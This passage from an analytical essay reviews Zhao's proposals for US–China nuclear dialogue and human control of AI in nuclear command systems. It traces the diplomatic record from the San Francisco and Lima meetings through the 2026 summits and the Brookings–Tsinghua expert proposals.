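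He also wanted more Track 2 talks, which involve only outside experts, and more Track 1.5 talks, which mix experts and officials. One purpose was to widen the debate inside China. China's nuclear experts had lost influence because Xi had concentrated power and officials tended to repeat his views. Zhao thought contact with foreigners could give these experts better arguments to use at home.

Zhao suggested that Americans bring their own disagreements to these meetings. Some in Washington think a larger US arsenal would deter China and encourage it to negotiate, while others think it would only make China build more. He wanted supporters of a tougher policy to attend too. Chinese participants might then see that the American response depends heavily on whether China's buildup looks defensive or coercive, and Beijing might decide to explain the buildup.

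The short-term prospects for this seem poor. Xi has sidelined the experts Zhao hopes to strengthen. In the July 2024 report, Zhao says that many of them must go through longer approval procedures before they can meet foreigners. That December, in *Dangerous Parallax* (2024), he expected stricter American visa and security rules to reduce exchanges further. Beijing may also object to foreign efforts to encourage debate about its nuclear policy, since it already suspects foreigners of stirring up unrest.

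### Discussing an unnamed country first

China wants the United States to adopt no first use and accept mutual vulnerability, and Washington is reluctant to do either. Zhao suggests that the two sides begin by discussing an unnamed country, so that neither has to change its policy or defend its record.

The two sides would ask what would make any country's no-first-use pledge believable. Zhao offers some possible signs:

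- The country does not keep vulnerable, fast-flying nuclear weapons near a likely war zone.
- Its published doctrine clearly defines first use and rules it out.
- It explains what domestic procedures exist to check that a leader's launch order is consistent with the pledge.

Even without agreement on a list, Chinese officials might better understand why Americans doubt their pledge. Discussions of mutual vulnerability could benefit even more from this approach. China is a weaker nuclear power than the United States but a stronger one than India, so Chinese participants would have to consider the question from both positions.

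The same method might work for AI. The two sides could discuss what an unnamed country would have to show to convince others that humans controlled its nuclear weapons, instead of asking about each other's command systems. Zhao does not suggest this, but it would partly avoid the secrecy problem.

### Correcting technical errors

Zhao also wants the two sides to correct specific mistakes about each other's weapons. Since at least 2020, Chinese experts have had the mistaken impression that the United States was putting conventional warheads on some of its intercontinental missiles. In 2023 the Pentagon reported that China might be interested in building conventional intercontinental missiles, and Zhao thinks the mistaken impression could be one reason for that interest.

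If China did build them, Washington might expand its missile defences, because it would consider a conventional attack on American territory more likely than a nuclear one. Beijing would then worry more about whether its nuclear missiles could get through.

Zhao gives two other examples. Chinese experts misread American officials' statements as evidence that the United States was developing nuclear hypersonic missiles, when the United States was limiting those missiles to conventional warheads. They also often claim that the United States is developing weapons to attack the ground from space, which Zhao says is wrong and has probably influenced China's own space plans. He thinks such errors should be easier to correct than beliefs about intentions, because each side can produce open-source evidence. That may be true of a missile's warhead, but errors about AI would be harder to correct because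 a photograph can't show what software does.

### Trading limits on short-range missiles

Zhao's most specific recent proposal concerns nuclear weapons for a regional war. In the Foreign Affairs article he argues that neither country's strategy relies on using nuclear weapons first, but each fears that the other will do so. China does not disclose how many of its DF-26s and other dual-capable missiles have nuclear roles, and American experts often assume that most do.

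Zhao wanted Donald Trump and Xi to start by discussing what would make a commitment to prevent first use credible. If that went well, the United States could offer to limit its nuclear deployments in the Asia-Pacific in return for limits on China's short-range nuclear systems.

This looks uneven, because Washington would mainly offer restraint in future deployments while China limited missiles it already has. But Beijing could still value the offer. In late 2024 Zhao wrote that possible American tactical nuclear deployments in the region alarmed China more than extra warheads on intercontinental missiles did. There is also reason to act early, since Zhao warned in 2022 that competition would be much harder to contain if China went beyond a secure ability to retaliate and sought forces for managing a limited nuclear war.

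Checking compliance would be difficult. Crews can reportedly change a DF-26's warhead quickly, so counting missiles would not show how many carried nuclear warheads. Limiting all DF-26s would be easier to check, but China would lose conventional weapons that it might want in a war over Taiwan.

If China separated its nuclear missiles from its conventional ones and disclosed where they were, American commanders would know which sites to avoid. Although this proposal has nothing to do with AI, it could do more than a rule about software to prevent an accidental strike on nuclear missiles. But the same information would help the United States target those missiles if it wanted to disarm China, which gives Beijing a reason to keep the ambiguity.

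### Why technical talks might help with a political problem

In his July 2024 report, Zhao attributes China's buildup largely to politics. He concedes that if specific American nuclear threats no longer drive Chinese policy, negotiations about nuclear weapons are less likely to restrain it. This raises the question of why talks about warning software would help.

Others give similar reasons for doubt. *Risks of Racing* (Tiedens 2026) finds that Russian and Chinese threat perceptions change relatively little in response to US actions, because of domestic politics and long-standing distrust. Zhang's explanation of the buildup depends on whom China's leaders consider their main adversary, and a briefing on fail-safe mechanisms won't change that.

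Politics can also prevent technical talks from working. In 2016 the United States planned to put a THAAD missile defence battery in South Korea. According to Zhao, Chinese experts sincerely believed that its radar would help American defences against China's nuclear missiles. American experts dismissed this, and political tension kept the two groups from examining the disagreement properly. Each side became more convinced of the other's bad faith. The example is awkward for Zhao, who thinks technical errors should be fairly easy to correct.

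Zhao proposes starting with the political principles that Beijing says it wants. Washington could show good will by agreeing to high-level talks about them, then press Beijing to explain what they require in practice. For example, China asks other countries to respect its "core interests", but its definition of these has widened from sovereignty over Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang to include its political system and economic development. Having to be specific might make Beijing notice the contradictions in its demands, and perhaps make it more willing to discuss practical nuclear questions.

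Zhao points to two Cold War precedents, but they are weak evidence that principles lead to working rules. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed on basic principles for their relationship, an agreement Zhao calls more symbolic than substantive. Later in the decade, the Helsinki process joined Soviet concerns about sovereignty to Western concerns about human rights. Zhao says researchers still debate whether it could have prepared the way for practical cooperation.

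The proposal is therefore unconvincing as a way to limit China's arsenal. It is better as a way to avoid an accidental war, because the two governments can reduce the danger of a false alarm without agreeing on why China has so many missiles. Even so, Zhao reports that Chinese experts blame the United States alone for the risk that a conventional war could turn nuclear. They find it hard to see an American conventional strike on Chinese missiles as anything but deliberate aggression, which would make that scenario very difficult to discuss.

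Faulty alarm-filtering software is a more promising subject for dialogue. Each government has reason to worry about its own software and can discuss the problem without admitting to threatening anyone. They could start with a rule that leaders must see the satellite and radar readings separately. Each country would benefit from following the rule even if the other did not.

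## How Washington and Beijing have responded

Neither government appears to have replied publicly to Zhao's proposal on AI. But both countries' leaders have endorsed human control over nuclear use, the first step he proposed, and have since agreed to a dialogue on AI.

There is little reason to credit Zhao with this commitment. His January 2024 article suggested what to do with an idea that officials already had. The press was predicting such a commitment before the article came out, and the United States had adopted the principle for its own forces in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

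### From San Francisco to Lima

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks and safety of advanced AI. They announced nothing about AI and nuclear weapons.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They discussed AI's risks, global governance and other shared concerns, according to Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). There was no joint statement and no second round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), the center's deputy director, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official conversation about AI.

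In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. China attended the summit but did not endorse the blueprint, which called for human control over actions that inform or carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons.

Two months later China accepted a narrower statement. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published by the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that the leaders spoke only about the decision, not about AI inside NC3. Software that filters warnings would fall under the Seoul wording but not clearly under the Lima wording. That may be why Beijing accepted only the Lima wording, though it may also have preferred a text it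 had negotiated with Washington alone.

Little happened over the next year and a half. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. In May 2026, however, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that the leaders had not discussed it in depth and that no talks had followed. In February 2026 the United States joined China in refusing to sign a declaration at the next military AI summit, in Spain. Thirty-five countries signed, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

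### A new dialogue, with no sign yet of nuclear weapons

Trump and Xi held talks in Beijing on 14 May 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that they agreed during the visit to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

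In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of consultations on trade and the economy.

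Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit. ChinaTechNews quoted the two governments' announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House listed two commitments on 25 September:

- a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November 2026
- a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

China's State Council confirmed both a day later. The main difference was the name, because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence" and Beijing does not. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but it reported no major breakthroughs. Beijing added in its account of the leaders' meeting that "AI must be kept under human control".

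US and Chinese officials have talked, and the phrase "next exchange" suggests that both governments counted the New York discussions as the first exchange. On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported Bessent's statement that the dialogue had been launched (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). It is unclear whether a separate session took place that month, and neither government appears to have published an agenda.

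There is also no public evidence that the dialogue has covered nuclear systems. The September commitments don't mention them, though an "AI incident" could presumably include one in a warning system. Bessent and He, who are in charge of the dialogue, are responsible for economic policy, while Zhao wanted defence officials at nuclear talks. They may have brought some with them, but a dialogue that grew out of trade talks seems poorly suited to deciding what an officer should see during a missile alert.

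### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, has the fullest account of the interview.

Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. His first description of the understanding would apply to a drone choosing a target, while the later one might apply only to the order that starts a campaign, and nobody has said what counts as "major".

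Beijing's description was more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes those words and reports that the two sides released no joint text on AI. Xi's statement is compatible with Bessent's but doesn't confirm it, because Xi had said much the same about AI in general at a Shanghai conference in July. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that as of late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

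If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes beyond Lima because it includes conventional operations. But it would still permit the accidental strike on Chinese nuclear missiles described earlier, because a human would have been involved throughout. It also would not require anyone to show a leader the separate sensor readings behind an alarm.

Another result of the trip may matter more to Zhao's main concern, nuclear war in general. Faisal, writing for the technology site Paktechstan, reports that China agreed for the first time to nuclear risk-reduction talks with both the United States and Russia, and that the three leaders issued a joint statement promising dialogue. Bessent also described a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear arsenals. China's agreement would be a real change from its earlier refusals. Still, a promise to talk does not limit anyone's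 weapons, and Trump, who announced the agreement, had an interest in presenting the trip as a success.

### Why Beijing is cautious

Zhao attributes much of China's reluctance to concern about who sets the rules. Beijing is suspicious of standards written by the United States, and it distrusts the word "responsible", which Washington used in the title of its 2023 declaration on military AI. It is also wary of deals with a technologically stronger party, perhaps because it fears that limits would keep China behind.

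China's refusal in Seoul fits this explanation well. The Lima meeting fits less neatly, because Xi and Biden agreed there that militaries should develop AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". Perhaps Beijing does not object to the word "responsible" when it helps define it.

Chinese experts describe a similar suspicion, but they put more of the blame on American conduct. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (November 2025), Xiao mentions Washington's export controls, investment screening and stated aim of "winning the AI race", and reports that China sees these as attempts to contain it and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, writes that Beijing sees the "unilateralism of specific countries", rather than the technologies themselves, as making the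 world less secure. Zhao would probably regard this as the Chinese side of a perception gap that also has an American side.

By September 2026 Xiao was criticizing both governments. Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI development as a threat. Beijing wanted serious technical talks but had not publicly said what they should cover, which left the Americans to propose much of the agenda. Beijing was partly responsible for that problem, since its worries about American standards gave it good reason to bring its own draft.

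Xiao's article also describes shock in Silicon Valley at how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came to the best American ones. If the gap keeps closing, technological weakness should give Beijing less reason to fear a deal. But the quality of a country's commercial models is weak evidence of the quality of its early warning software, and Beijing may still believe it is behind in that area.

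Sun gives a more practical reason for caution. Nuclear forces are so sensitive that neither country will reveal much about them soon, and neither could easily verify the other's promises. Sun therefore advises them to build on the principle they already share before starting detailed military talks. They could take it to the United Nations and ask Britain, France and Russia to endorse it. They could also divide nuclear operations into stages, from deployment to the final decision, and look for risks at each stage. Sun calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 "unrealistic" and wants the two sides to find red lines they can both accept.

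This is close to Zhao's sequence, in which principle comes before rules. They differ mainly on pace. Zhao wants officials to move on to specifics, whereas Sun would leave much of the detail to outside experts for now.

### Two meanings of human control

Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more willing to discuss specifics. The first of eight recommendations in the May 2026 paper is that the two leaders reaffirm human control and that their officials compare what each side means by it. Jiang's own explanation shows why that comparison is needed. Jiang writes that the purpose of human control is to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorized decisions and so to secure the national leadership's absolute control of nuclear weapons.

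Americans who discuss human control are usually thinking of machines, but Jiang is also thinking of a disobedient general. Lonergan similarly observes that China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Party as well as to international security. An American negotiator might therefore ask how a leader can tell whether software is wrong, while a Chinese negotiator might ask how to ensure that nobody can act without the leader. A system could handle one problem well and the other badly. For example, a network that sends every alarm directly to the leader would strengthen the leader's authority, but it would also bypass officers who might have noticed a mistake.

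Jiang is less encouraging about whether expert talks change anything. Jiang mentions the 2021 study of cyber risks to NC3, on which Zhao was consulted, then writes that the US–China Track 2 dialogue called for attention to those risks but its points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes". The later agreements have not clearly changed this. The September channel might help after an intrusion, but neither government has publicly promised to stay out of the other's nuclear command systems.

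### What Americans want from the talks

The Trump administration wants some guardrails but not regulation. Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulating AI could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. In the same interview, he said American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

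Lonergan treats the September agreements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. Lonergan thinks the agreements make sense only if nobody mistakes them for arms control. They contain no means of enforcement or verification, would not slow either country's work on AI, and would not change the balance between the two. The United States and the Soviet Union used confidence-building measures during the Cold War, and Lonergan thinks their experience is of some use here, though AI brings new difficulties.

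This view suits a White House that dislikes binding rules. It may be less welcome to Chinese diplomats, who Zhao says increasingly insist on legally binding treaties. But both governments accepted the informal arrangements in September, so China's preference for binding treaties may be weaker in practice than in multilateral debates.

CNAS wanted to go further. Before the May summit, it urged Trump to reaffirm human control and to move discussions of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details. This is the American position closest to Zhao's. *AI and Nuclear Command*, which the Arms Control Association published in November 2026, likewise argues mainly that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. These recommendations show that the idea has support, but not that officials have adopted it.

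The existing US–China military hotline has a poor record. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins recalls that Chinese officials refused American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days.

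Xiao suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and building from there. That is sensible but doesn't answer Freeman's objection, because a contact who needs Xi's approval is no faster than a hotline. Leaders could agree in advance on a few messages that a duty officer may send without approval, such as "this was not an attack and we are investigating", though the recipient would still have to believe them.

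### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

The most developed proposals on military AI from the two countries' experts appeared in early September 2026, about two weeks before the Washington summit. They came out of a Track 2 dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua CISS have run since 2019. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang each wrote from a national perspective in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. AsiaOne, again carrying a Reuters story, reported the main points:

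| Subject | Sisson and Jiang | Zhao |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | Jiang wants an explicit red line against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons by itself. | Begins from the same principle. |
| Meaning of human control | Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control". | Wants talks to settle how much human oversight is enough. |
| Cyberattacks on NC3 | Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled attack on it. Jiang would forbid AI to attack it autonomously. | Not one of his three subjects for AI talks. |
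| Civilian infrastructure | Sisson would apply the same rule to strategically important systems. Jiang wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare. | Not one of his three subjects. |
| AI incidents | Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline. | Proposes fail-safe mechanisms, which limit the harm when a system fails. |
| Preparing leaders | Not among the reported proposals. | Wants realistic simulations for decision-makers. |

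Jiang's concerns most closely match Zhao's proposals on the meaning of human control. Jiang worries that the two countries could use identical language to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, a problem Zhao's second and third steps are meant to fix. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the dialogue's American and Chinese teams wrote separate glossaries of AI terms so that each could see exactly what the other meant. Nuclear negotiators could likewise start with separate definitions of human control before attempting a common one.

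Zhao differs most from Sisson and Jiang on cyberattacks. Zhao's short passage on AI is about how each country runs its own systems, while Sisson and Jiang also consider what one country's AI might do to the other's. Jiang describes how one side's defensive software could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and how the other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Zhao's proposals for safety testing might make such software more reliable, but they do not cover what either government should do after such an incident.

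Sisson's rule would still let a person order an attack on China's NC3, and Beijing might find a deliberate attack more alarming than a malfunction. In the May paper, Jiang stays closer to the position that Chinese experts generally took in the 2021 study, proposing that both countries explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems inside each other's NC3 or feed them corrupted data. The September red line seems easier for Washington to accept because it restricts only what AI may do on its own.

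In the May paper, Jiang also discusses two of Zhao's wider themes, fail-safe reviews and no first use. Each country could carry out a fail-safe review alone, then share whatever it can discuss openly. Jiang reports that some Chinese experts think a no-first-use pledge would make NC3 simpler and relieve leaders of time pressure, because a state that will not use nuclear weapons first has less need to decide quickly. Launch under attack would bring that pressure back, regardless of China's pledge.

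Neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings–Tsinghua proposals. Later in September they agreed on an incident channel that resembles Jiang's hotline, but they had already planned talks on AI, and nothing they have announced puts the channel under military control. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry already handles both AI and nuclear weapons, which makes it an obvious place to send such ideas, whereas in Washington the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon share the work. Trump and Xi will have another chance to discuss the issue in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.
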